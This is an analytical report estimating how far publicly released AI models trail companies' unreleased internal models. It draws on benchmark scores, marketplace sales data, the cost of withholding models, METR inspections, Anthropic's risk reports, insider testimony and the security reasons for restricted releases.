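Unreleased models also mean that open-weight models are further behind the research frontier than their published lags suggest. Epoch AI points out that the leading companies do not always release their best models, and Raschka adds that they may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier with private ones. Measuring the lag from the research frontier requires adding at least the preparation delay of the closed model that first reached the same score. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that model was Claude Fable 5.1. If Anthropic had it working six weeks before release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about four and a half months behind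 the research frontier on 3 December, instead of three.

### Scoring an internal model after its release

After a company releases a model, outsiders can score it and compare it with the best model that was public on an earlier date, when the new model already existed internally. This comparison directly measures a past capability gap.

OpenAI's o3 is a good case because the company announced it on 20 December 2024, almost four months before releasing it on 16 April 2025. It scores 147.1, while o1, the best public model on the day of the announcement, scores 142.7. The gap was therefore 4.4 points, or 3.8 months at the trend rate. Both scores are uncertain, and if their errors are independent, the 90 percent range for the gap is about 2 to 6.5 points.

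The gap stayed at 4.4 points for more than three months. On 31 March, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced it to 2.4 points, and on 16 April the release of o3 closed it. The public had waited 117 days for a model as good as o3, which also comes to 3.8 months.

The score is for the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April. If the model improved after December, the gap at the announcement was smaller than 4.4 points. But if OpenAI or a rival had something better than o3 in December, the research frontier was further ahead than this estimate. The method also covers only models that companies eventually release, so it can't yet measure the gap for models that were still internal in December 2026.

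The closest public substitute for Mythos Preview is Fable 5, which scores 162.5. When Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, the best public model was GPT-5.3 Codex, with 156.2. That makes the gap 6.3 points, or more than five months of progress at the trend rate. This estimate is probably too high, because the staff had an early version.

OpenAI's releases then closed most of the gap. GPT-5.4 Pro cut it to 3.9 points on 5 March, and GPT-5.5 Pro cut it to 0.8 points on 23 April, almost seven weeks before Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale.

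## What market data say about the cost of waiting

A developer that keeps a better model to itself gives up sales. The loss depends on how many customers switch to better models and how soon. Zhang, Zhang and Xu measured both using weekly sales on OpenRouter, the marketplace on which they also based their release game.

### How fast a model loses its share

Zhang, Zhang and Xu rebuilt the sales record mostly from archived copies of OpenRouter's web pages, from February 2024 to October 2026. The record covers 358 model versions from 41 developers. A version is one fixed set of trained parameters, so its ability never changes, and developers rarely change its price. To calculate each version's share of revenue in a given week, they multiplied the amount of text it processed by its list price, then divided by the total for all paid versions.

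A version counted as frontier if its capability at release was in the top tenth of everything then on sale, and 62 versions qualified. New models need a few weeks to build up customers, so the baseline was each version's revenue share in its fourth week. The median frontier version had lost half of that share twelve weeks later, three quarters after twenty weeks, and 96 percent after a year. The revenue-share half-life is therefore twelve weeks, and it stays between 10 and 14 weeks under other reasonable definitions of the frontier.

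Customers leave much faster in some uses than in others. The table gives half-lives for shares of text processed, because OpenRouter doesn't publish revenue by use.

| Use | Share of classified traffic | Half-life of a frontier version's share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks |
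| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | No measurable decline |

The twelve-week figure therefore largely reflects how programmers behave. A company whose customers mostly wanted translation could wait a long time without losing many of them.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu examined 277 applications and found that the apps themselves were switching models, so the decline did not come only from old apps losing users to new ones. A new frontier version typically entered an app's ten most-used models within a week of reaching OpenRouter.

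### Who takes the lost share

To find out where the share went, Zhang, Zhang and Xu used versions more than six months old whose prices had not changed as a baseline, assuming that customers found these as attractive as before. If these versions lose share in a given week, the rest of the market must have become correspondingly more attractive, and the sales record shows which models gained.

By this method, newer versions from rival developers accounted for 84 percent of what a frontier version lost in its first year, and newer versions from its own developer accounted for 14 percent. Price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of the loss. The split depends on the assumptions. If customers prefer to stay with the same developer, its own newer versions account for about a third of the loss, though rivals still account for 79 percent. The shares can add up to more than 100 percent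 because some customers also return to the old version. If only the best tenth of each week's new arrivals count as frontier, the rivals' share falls to about two thirds.

The most direct test does not confirm that rivals are responsible for the fall in a version's share. The share fell by 23 percent on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival release, and by 21 percent in the few four-week periods without one. Comparable rivals arrive more than once every two weeks, so even in a month without a release, customers are still moving to the previous month's models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu conclude that this test cannot separate the effect of one release from that of the next. Their attribution to rivals therefore depends on the accounting method and its assumption about old versions.

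If the market data are right, a model also becomes less competitive while its developer holds it back, because rivals improve at the same rate whether or not it is on sale. A finished model left unchanged for twelve weeks would launch with roughly half the market share it could have had at the start.

### A smaller share of a larger market

A version's market share can fall sharply while its revenue stays nearly the same, if the market grows enough. A version with 10 percent of a $100 million market earns $10 million. If its share drops to 0.8 percent while the market grows to $1.2 billion, it still earns $9.6 million.

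That is close to what happened on OpenRouter. Paid revenue there grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, and the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 percent less than in its fourth week. But the 8 percent figure covers just 28 versions, and those that developers withdrew earlier had lost share faster. If the frontier is instead defined by each week's arrivals, the median version still on sale after a year earned 39 percent less.

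OpenRouter also grew unusually fast. Its paid revenue rose between tenfold and thirtyfold a year, while OpenAI's total revenue roughly tripled and Anthropic's rose about four and a half times. If OpenRouter had grown only as fast as those developers, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent in its first year.

Waiting still has a cost in a growing market, because the market grows whether a developer releases now or later. The developer's share determines how much of that market it gets in the meantime.

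### Whom the marketplace leaves out

OpenRouter's sales data exclude contracts that large companies negotiate directly with a developer, as well as the developers' own products, such as ChatGPT. These omissions are large. According to PitchBook (2026), 80 percent of Anthropic's business comes from enterprises, and more than 1,000 of its customers have contracts worth over $1 million a year.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu expect the two missing groups to differ from OpenRouter users in opposite directions. Large companies switch more slowly because they test a model thoroughly before they depend on it. A developer's own app usually switches everyone to the new model on release day, so the old version loses its users at least as fast as on OpenRouter. But this switch is between models from the same company, so it is little evidence of how many users would leave for a rival with a better one.

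### What a month of waiting costs

The demand estimates also let us calculate what a developer loses by holding a model back. The paper contains the inputs for this calculation but not the calculation itself.

Take again the market in which three equally good developers have 27 percent each, with the rest going to an open-weight alternative. A developer whose internal model is 0.3 standard deviations ahead, or about three and a half months of frontier progress, would gain 19 points of market share by releasing it. At a profit margin of 60 percent, the cost of withholding it for a month is

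0.19 × 0.60 / 12 = 0.0095,

or 0.95 percent of the market's annual revenue. In a $100 billion market, that is $950 million a month. The real market may be around that size or larger, since Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

At this margin, holding one point of market share for a month is worth 0.05 percent of the market's annual revenue. The table changes one assumption at a time.

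| Situation | Share if it releases the model | Share if it withholds it | Monthly cost (% of annual market revenue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 3.5 months | 46% | 27% | 0.95 |
| Lead of 1 month | 32% | 27% | 0.25 |
| Lead of 2 months | 37% | 27% | 0.5 |
| Lead of 6 months | 60% | 27% | 1.65 |
| One rival already sells an equally good model | 36% | 20% | 0.8 |
| The developer sells a model halfway between its old and new ones | 46% | 36% | 0.5 |
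| Customers respond half as strongly to capability | 36% | 27% | 0.45 |
| Profit margin of 44% | 46% | 27% | 0.7 |

A larger lead costs more to keep secret, which supports the argument from competition. The cost is nearly as high when a rival has already caught up, because the developer is then losing customers it could have kept. The least expensive way for a developer to reduce this cost is to sell a model halfway between its current public model and its best one. This avoids almost half of the cost, and customers can't tell that a better model exists.

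The margin is uncertain too. Zhang, Zhang and Xu could not observe margins for closed models, so they used a range of 40 to 80 percent, estimated by comparing the original developers' prices for open-weight models with those of the cheapest outside hosts. PitchBook estimates Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter of 2026 at about 44 percent, near the bottom of that range.

For the market as a whole, the estimate of 0.95 percent is probably too high, mainly because OpenRouter's customers switch more readily than most. A developer short of computing power might also be unable to serve the customers it won. Slow switching alone delays the gain more than it shrinks it, because customers who take weeks to arrive also take weeks to leave.

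But the calculation counts only the sales lost during the wait, and customers may stay with a developer for its later models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu studied 47 releases that each greatly improved the developer's position relative to the leading group. The developer's capability advantage shrank from 0.51 standard deviations to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. The revenue it had gained did not measurably decline over that year, though the estimate is imprecise. If early releases win customers for that long, or secure a large contract that a rival would otherwise have signed, a month's delay could cost much more than a month's sales.

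### Do developers have only a few months to earn back their costs?

Dean Ball made a stronger claim about delay in June 2026, when the US government was limiting access to the newest models (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #76*). In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball argued that developers recoup a significant fraction of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after its release. Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink, so "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window". Ball is a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, but may also have an interest in the question, since The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 27, 2026* (2026) refers to "OpenAI's own Dean Ball".

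The sales data support the idea that a model has a narrow window for earning revenue. By the time a developer announces that it will retire a version, typically eleven months after release, the version has earned 88 percent of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter. If a finished model's potential share halves every twelve weeks, whether or not it is on sale, a simple calculation shows that waiting a month loses 22 percent of its lifetime revenue in a market that isn't growing. In a market growing as fast as Anthropic's revenue did, the loss is about 12 percent, because the same share earns more in later months.

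The data do not support the claim about margins, because list prices of existing versions hardly fall when better ones arrive, and the old versions lose customers instead.

Ball's point about training costs is also only partly right. Zhang, Zhang and Xu calculate that a model whose final training run cost between $100 million and $1 billion needs to reach annualized revenue of roughly $300 million to $3 billion within a month of launch to pay for that run. Across ten closed models, they estimate that lifetime revenue, minus the cost of serving customers, ranges from 0.1 to 28 times the training cost, with a median of 2.6, though most of the training cost estimates are rough.

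The final run is a small part of the spending, however. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on computing for research as on the final training runs of the models they released that year. Much of that research is also used in later models. The advantage a developer gains from this research halves in about 12 to 17 months, while a single version's market share halves in twelve weeks. A delay of a few weeks therefore permanently loses the developer some sales, but most of what it paid for keeps its value.

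### Valuations and company accounts

Investors might know or guess how good a company's unreleased models are, and its valuation would then partly reflect their quality. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in December 2025 to $965 billion by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that the company was nearing a $1 trillion valuation without having released Mythos widely.

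Anthropic's sales were growing very fast, which could also explain the rise without a bet on Mythos. PitchBook explains the $965 billion with revenue and margins alone, calculating that the price requires $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 at gross margins of 40 to 50 percent. Even if investors did pay extra for Mythos, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so the price would not be evidence about models they had not heard of.

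A valuation is also too imprecise to measure a lag of a few months. By the calculation above, selling a model with a 3.5-month lead for three months in a $100 billion market earns an extra $2.9 billion. That is 0.3 percent of a $965 billion valuation, far too little to distinguish from other influences on the price. Investors would pay much more for a lead they expected to grow, for instance because the model speeds up research, but the price would then depend mostly on their forecast of that growth.

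Company accounts are more reliable than valuations but contain even less information about unreleased models. In October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before first selling shares to the public. According to the prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company's models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research. This confirms that internal models are useful to Anthropic but does not show how much better they are than the ones it sells. Developers also do not disclose how they split their spending between models for sale and research for later ones, so a rise in spending is not evidence of a hidden lead.

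Company accounts give some evidence about competition outside OpenRouter. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by its standards. He attributes this partly to customers disliking several of its recent models while being impressed by OpenAI's Astra, though seasonal effects may also have contributed. Prediction markets implied that the news cut Anthropic's value by only about 4 percent. Mowshowitz thinks the drop was small because traders already knew that its models had been doing less well. If so, they were reacting to the quality of public models.

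### Could prediction markets reveal unreleased models?

People can also bet on when a company will release a model or which company will have the best one on a given date. Employees know things about both questions that outsiders don't, and a few large bets from them could move the odds.

Insiders do seem to bet on other subjects. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports growing concern about people betting on events they are connected to. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 78,496 bets on unlikely outcomes on the prediction market Polymarket and identified 152 suspicious accounts in markets on military events. It also warns that others may be able to spot such bets and act on them quickly. This makes it plausible that private knowledge about AI models reaches prices in the same way, although the suspicious accounts it identified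 were not betting on AI releases.

Even in a well-informed market, odds on a release date would help predict when a preparation delay will end, but not when the model first worked or how good it is. Bets on the best model normally depend on a public ranking, so a model that its developer never releases would not affect who wins.

### Pressure to release

Sales data measure the pressure to release, but the lag also depends on what a developer gains by waiting. A monthly cost of 0.95 percent of annual market revenue is compatible with a lag of one month or of ten. At that rate, the fifteen weeks between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 would have cost Anthropic about 3.3 percent of a year's market revenue. The real cost was probably lower, partly because Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in the meantime, but the company was evidently willing to bear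 it.

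## What inspections and disclosures show about unreleased models

Release dates, test scores and sales figures give indirect evidence about unreleased models. In 2026 a few outsiders used internal models or read data about them, and the companies published some details themselves. The most direct evidence comes from METR, which inspected four companies in the spring and spent eleven weeks at one of them in the autumn.

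### METR's inspection of four companies

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March, along with non-public information about the models' abilities, their use inside each company and the pace of progress. METR tested these models and some public ones to find out whether AI agents could operate inside a company without permission, so anything it learned about the gap between internal and public models was a by-product.

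METR's *Progress Report* describes the internal agents' abilities in absolute terms. The agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but did much worse when a task needed strategic judgment. To estimate how far public models lag behind these agents, someone would have to compare these results with a public model's results on the same tasks.

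METR reportedly also found that none of the shared models was significantly more capable than the best model publicly documented by 19 May, the day it published the report. The limits calculated below hold only if this finding is accurate, and it does not appear in the report's executive summary or in the *Progress Report*.

Developers may document a model that the public cannot use. The best model that had been documented by 19 May was probably Mythos Preview, whose system card Anthropic had published on 7 April. At that stage only certain customers could use it, according to Anthropic's risk assessment of the model. Fable 5, a close relative of Mythos Preview, became available to the public on 9 June.

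| Event | Days after 16 February | Days after 16 March |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic documents Mythos Preview (7 April) | 50 | 22 |
| METR publishes its report (19 May) | 92 | 64 |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 (9 June) | 113 | 85 |

If the finding holds, the best model at these four companies was no better than Mythos Preview when METR got access. On the day Fable 5 came out, the public was at most 113 days (3.7 months) behind the companies if they shared their models at the start of the window, or 85 days (2.8 months) if they shared them at the end. These limits could be higher because the finding is qualified by the word "significantly". If METR would have treated a 2-point lead as insignificant, the limit grows by about a month, at the rate of 25 points a year that scaling01 fitted to Anthropic's models.

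The finding would also supply information missing from the retrospective comparison of scores. That method put the gap at 6.3 points on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, but it could not rule out a better model at another company.

### What the inspection could have missed

Any company could leave the exercise without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information. The four named companies all stayed, so if a company did leave unannounced, it must have been a fifth participant.

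The redactions are a bigger problem for estimating the lag. Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted these redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A detail that mattered for the lag but not for the risk could have been removed without a note. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities. Even if METR saw which company led in research, and by how much, the report does not give *x*, the distance between the frontier and the nearest developer that keeps releasing.

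METR also depended on the companies to hand over their best models. A company could have withheld one, but would have had to leave it out of the accompanying data too. The exercise covered only one month and no Chinese developers.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its second exercise, METR examined a single company in more depth. From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees studied Anthropic from the inside and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw benchmark results for released and unreleased models, but Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models themselves. The spring exercise was therefore the better test of what internal models could do, though the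 autumn one had better data on how fast they were improving.

METR's main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for this drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

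Anthropic's internal lead in months depends on this pace. Brinton calculated an average lead of 5 points from METR's chart, which equals 2.4 months at 25 points a year, or 4.3 months at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for the best public models of all companies. The shorter figure is better if Anthropic held the frontier, because the release lag depends on how fast the frontier was moving. Both figures are rough, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* warns that scores on Anthropic's index are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because Anthropic uses internal benchmarks as well as public ones.

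The internal data also changed the apparent shape of progress. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That reading no longer fits when the recent internal models are included, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. Extending the trend in public scores would have underestimated Anthropic's internal models.

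The redaction rules were better than in the spring. Anthropic could again remove non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, but METR had the right to disclose the removals and say whether any finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that could speed up other developers. Readers know that METR's conclusions rest on more than the published index, but they cannot check how much more. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

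### Model 2

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the clearest public description of an unreleased model. The report, published on 14 August, covers the company's models as of 15 July and describes two internal ones. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Model 2 was better, and staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating training data.

Mythos 5 is the version of Fable 5 with looser safeguards for selected users, so comparing a model with Mythos 5 is close to comparing it with what the public could buy. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been.

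Two sets of scores show how large the improvement was. The index scores below come from a social media post quoted in 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026). The others are for CoBench, an internal test of 449 real research and development problems at Anthropic, which 吕 (2026) describes in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*.

| Model | Anthropic's index | CoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.9 | 54.8% |
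| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 162.8 | 62.8% |

Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the index, a lead of about three weeks at 25 points of progress a year. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz estimates the lead at about a month, but suspects that the index understates the difference because Anthropic had little reason to give a model meant for its own staff a broad range of general skills.

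The CoBench result supports this suspicion. If each model tried each problem once, chance would usually shift the difference between two models' scores by no more than about 6 points. Model 2's lead of 12.5 points over Mythos 5 is well above that. The lead also covers more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5's score and 85 percent, the lowest score Anthropic would expect from a system that could replace its technical staff.

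CoBench scores also suggest a much longer lag. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had finished by 7 April, scored 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. If that difference is real, the model Anthropic sold to the public on 15 July was more than three months behind its internal models at research work. But the difference could easily be chance, and nobody has published CoBench scores for other companies' public models. The results are still a reason to expect a longer lag in AI research than in general ability.

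Anthropic told Axios, for *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains and never intends to release. Model 2 therefore has no preparation delay in the usual sense, and its lead is better measured by when the public got a model as good. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, 48 days after the date the *Risk Report* covers. The system card gives Mythos 5.1 an index score of 162.0, with a 95 percent range of 158.2 to 169.0. Its score is within 0.8 points of Model 2's, a tiny difference compared with that range, so the public had probably caught up in general ability. The public may not have caught up in research ability, since Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 comparable to Mythos 5 in that area.

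The full wait was longer than 48 days, because Model 2 already existed on 15 July. Anthropic has not published the date when it first worked. Fable 5.1 was probably also well into development by 15 July. Its knowledge cutoff is June 2026, so Anthropic released it no more than three months after collecting its newest training text.

Model 2's small lead on the index could be consistent with Brinton's average of 5 points. Fable 5's release falls about halfway through the seven months that Brinton's average covers. If Anthropic's internal lead was 1.5 points throughout the second half, it must have averaged 8.5 points in the first. It may have been that large while the company had Mythos Preview and sold only weaker models. If it wasn't, Anthropic had something better than Model 2 by September.

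### How far to trust a company's own report

A company knows more about its models than any inspector does, but it also chooses how to describe them. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

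The difference mattered because a doubling of the pace is one of Anthropic's warning thresholds. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public sentence may therefore have been accurate, but it left out how close the judgment was.

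METR had been harsher about Anthropic's previous report, from February. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey about the model's usefulness had a small sample and coarse questions.

Anthropic also had reasons to understate or overstate its progress. Reporting a speed-up below two avoids a threshold, while 吕 argues that disclosing a stronger unreleased model shortly before a stock market listing signals to investors that the company is still at the frontier. Specific scores deserve more trust than adjectives, especially when an outside evaluator has seen the private version and could object to a false score. Anthropic's figures for Model 2 are therefore more trustworthy than its description of the model as a noticeable improvement.

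The schedule of these documents limits their value for estimating a lag of a few months. Anthropic publishes a system card when it releases a model, which is too late to help estimate the current gap. Its risk reports cover unreleased models, but they come out every three to six months and describe the situation up to a month before publication. If two reports are four months apart, the information in the first can be about five months old when the second appears, which is longer than many estimates of the lag.

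Legal duties could supply data more regularly. To comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, the European Union's code of practice and other rules, Anthropic maintains a framework that sets out how it assesses and reduces severe risks. A regulator could learn a good deal about internal models from such assessments, but they are not designed to measure how far public models lag behind.

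Evaluators who work inside a company are better placed than outsiders to examine its unreleased models. METR has proposed regular evidence on internal development, including how much automation is speeding it up. Estimating how far public models lag internal ones would require the date each model first worked and its scores on a fixed set of tests at that date. Publishing this data after a three-month delay would reveal little about how to build the models.

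### What the mathematical proofs show

Unreleased models have also produced results that anyone can examine. By late November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of other problems. In a report for Axios, Mills presents both as a public display of the unreleased models' power.

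The proofs show that the companies had systems with these abilities, and unlike benchmark scores, proofs cannot be inflated by training on test questions. But a system consists of a model, its computing power, its tools and the people who guide it, so a company could prove a theorem that no customer has proved even if both used the same model. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that the companies have something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users.

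Repeated attempts show how much this could matter. If a model has a chance *p* of finding a proof in one attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose a public model finds a particular proof once in 10,000 attempts on average. A customer who tries once will almost certainly fail, but a company that makes 10,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of finding it at least once. An internal model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has the same chance after 100 attempts. An outsider who sees only the finished proof cannot tell whether it came from many attempts with the public model or far fewer with a better internal one.

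Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof, so nobody has to read the 9,999 failed attempts. In business or medicine, picking out the one good answer may cost more than producing it. The calculation assumes that the public model has some chance of success. If the model lacks a necessary idea, *p* is practically zero and more computing will not help. Attempts are also not independent, since a model that misses an idea once will tend to miss it again.

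To test whether public models could match these results, researchers would have to give the best public model the same tools, guidance and computing budget the company used, and make sure it had not seen the solution. A success would mean the company's advantage was mainly in resources. If the public model failed and the internal one succeeded with the same budget, that would be strong evidence that the internal model is better. Mills mentions no such comparison. The comparison becomes harder to run over time, because models trained after a proof appears may learn it from their training text.

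Selection is another difficulty, because a company has strong reason to announce a famous proof and little reason to list the problems the same model failed to solve. OpenAI's hundreds of results are more informative than one theorem, because a model tailored to a single problem could not have produced them. But the success rate depends on how many problems OpenAI tried, and even a high rate could result from a large budget.

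The proofs make a large gap in mathematics more plausible, but they are not enough to estimate the lag in months. Recording when a public model first reproduces one of the results from scratch, with a known budget, would measure the lag for this one skill.

### Insiders' testimony

The proofs are a small part of Mills's report of 24 November, whose main claims come from more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They told Mills that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. They also said that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely.

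In the answers Mills quotes, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed safety but neither confirmed nor denied that their internal models are far ahead of their public ones. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even at a cost.

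Mills gives no benchmark scores, model names or dates of first use, so we can't convert "far more powerful" directly into months. The closest comparison is the earlier jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which impressed the same kind of people. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.6 scored about 155 and Fable 5, the public stand-in for Mythos Preview, scored 162.5. At 25 points a year, that 7.5-point difference is about 3.6 months of progress. Staff could therefore describe a model as far more powerful than anything on sale even if the lag were under four months.

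The two dozen sources don't amount to two dozen independent observations, because several may have seen the same demonstration or heard about it from the same colleague. People who want their company to slow down also have a reason to talk to a journalist. METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey applies here too, since even employees who use a model every day find it hard to judge how much it helps them. But with so many sources, the story is unlikely to rest on one person's exaggeration, and the sources describe models newer than any METR examined in the spring.

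One way to weigh testimony against an inspection is to ask how likely each would be if the lag were short and if it were long. Suppose the lag is either three months or six, with even odds, and insiders would call their models far more powerful with a probability of 70 percent in the first case and 90 percent in the second. Hearing that testimony should raise the probability of six months from 50 to 56 percent. Suppose instead that an inspection finds no internal model significantly better than the best one documented about two months later. If that finding has a probability of 80 percent with a short lag and 10 percent with a long one, allowing for a hidden model or a lenient test, it should lower the probability of six months from 50 to 11 percent. These percentages are illustrative, but vague testimony will seldom change an estimate much, because insiders would probably say much the same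 in either case.

An inspection also loses value with age. METR's window closed on 16 March, more than eight months before Mills's report. At 25 points a year, the frontier would have risen by about 17 points in that time. A company could have pulled well ahead since then without contradicting METR's findings. METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026, which would test the insiders' claim far better than more interviews.

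## Why a developer may hold back its best model

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model, and announced that it would not sell the model to the public. Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous models, did not require it to withhold the model. If the argument from competition is right, such decisions should be rare and short-lived.

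Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that Mythos Preview was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, that its developer initially withheld entirely from the public. OpenAI was being cautious about effects it could not foresee, while Anthropic had watched Mythos Preview break into real software. This comparison covers only models that companies chose to announce.

### Fifteen weeks without a public release

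The scores below are Epoch AI's, and the last column shows the highest score among models on sale that day.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Best public score |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get an early version of Mythos Preview | 156.2 |
| 5 March | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 |
| 7 April | Anthropic documents Mythos Preview and offers it to selected organisations | 158.6 |
| 16 April | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 | 158.6 |
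| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| 28 May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.8 | 161.7 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 under a government order | 161.7 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | 162.5 |

In the meantime, Anthropic expanded restricted access beyond a small group of partners to include several hundred organisations that run infrastructure, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

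After GPT-5.5 Pro launched, Anthropic waited another 47 days to release Fable 5, even though GPT-5.5 Pro almost matched Fable 5's eventual score. Competition may still have shortened the wait. In the month before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards against hacking. It also said that it accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model as soon as it safely could.

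### Danger of misuse

In testing, Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. Anthropic gave this as the main reason for restricting the model.

A developer can reduce the danger without withholding the whole model. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for risky requests. When a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

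How long users waited for a model this strong therefore depended on their subject. Accountants got nearly the full model on 9 June, while biologists mostly still got Opus 4.8, which scores 4.8 points lower on Epoch AI's index. Biologists could instead buy GPT-5.5 Pro, which is only 0.8 points behind Fable 5, if OpenAI's safeguards allowed their questions.

### A head start for defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* offers a reason to restrict a model for a while and then release it. It models a race over newly discovered software flaws as a game played in weekly rounds. To protect users, a defender must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take nine weeks to install. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the published patch. Each step's weekly chance of success depends on the player's AI model.

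If a step succeeds with probability *κ* each week, it takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, the estimated chances are 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for writing an exploit, so an attacker needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks.

The same calculation for both sides gives the following averages for a single flaw. They exclude the attacker's option of studying the patch. The averages follow from the paper's estimates, but the paper does not report them.

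| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Releasing the model to everyone increases the attacker's lead from 1.5 weeks to 3.1. If only the defender has it, the patch comes out first.

The researchers solved the game for each step in a series of five models. Because the chances of success are uncertain, they drew 150 sets of values for each step and found the best policy for each set.

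| New model (previous model) | Draws in which early access was best | Median head start | Fall in attacks compared with public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
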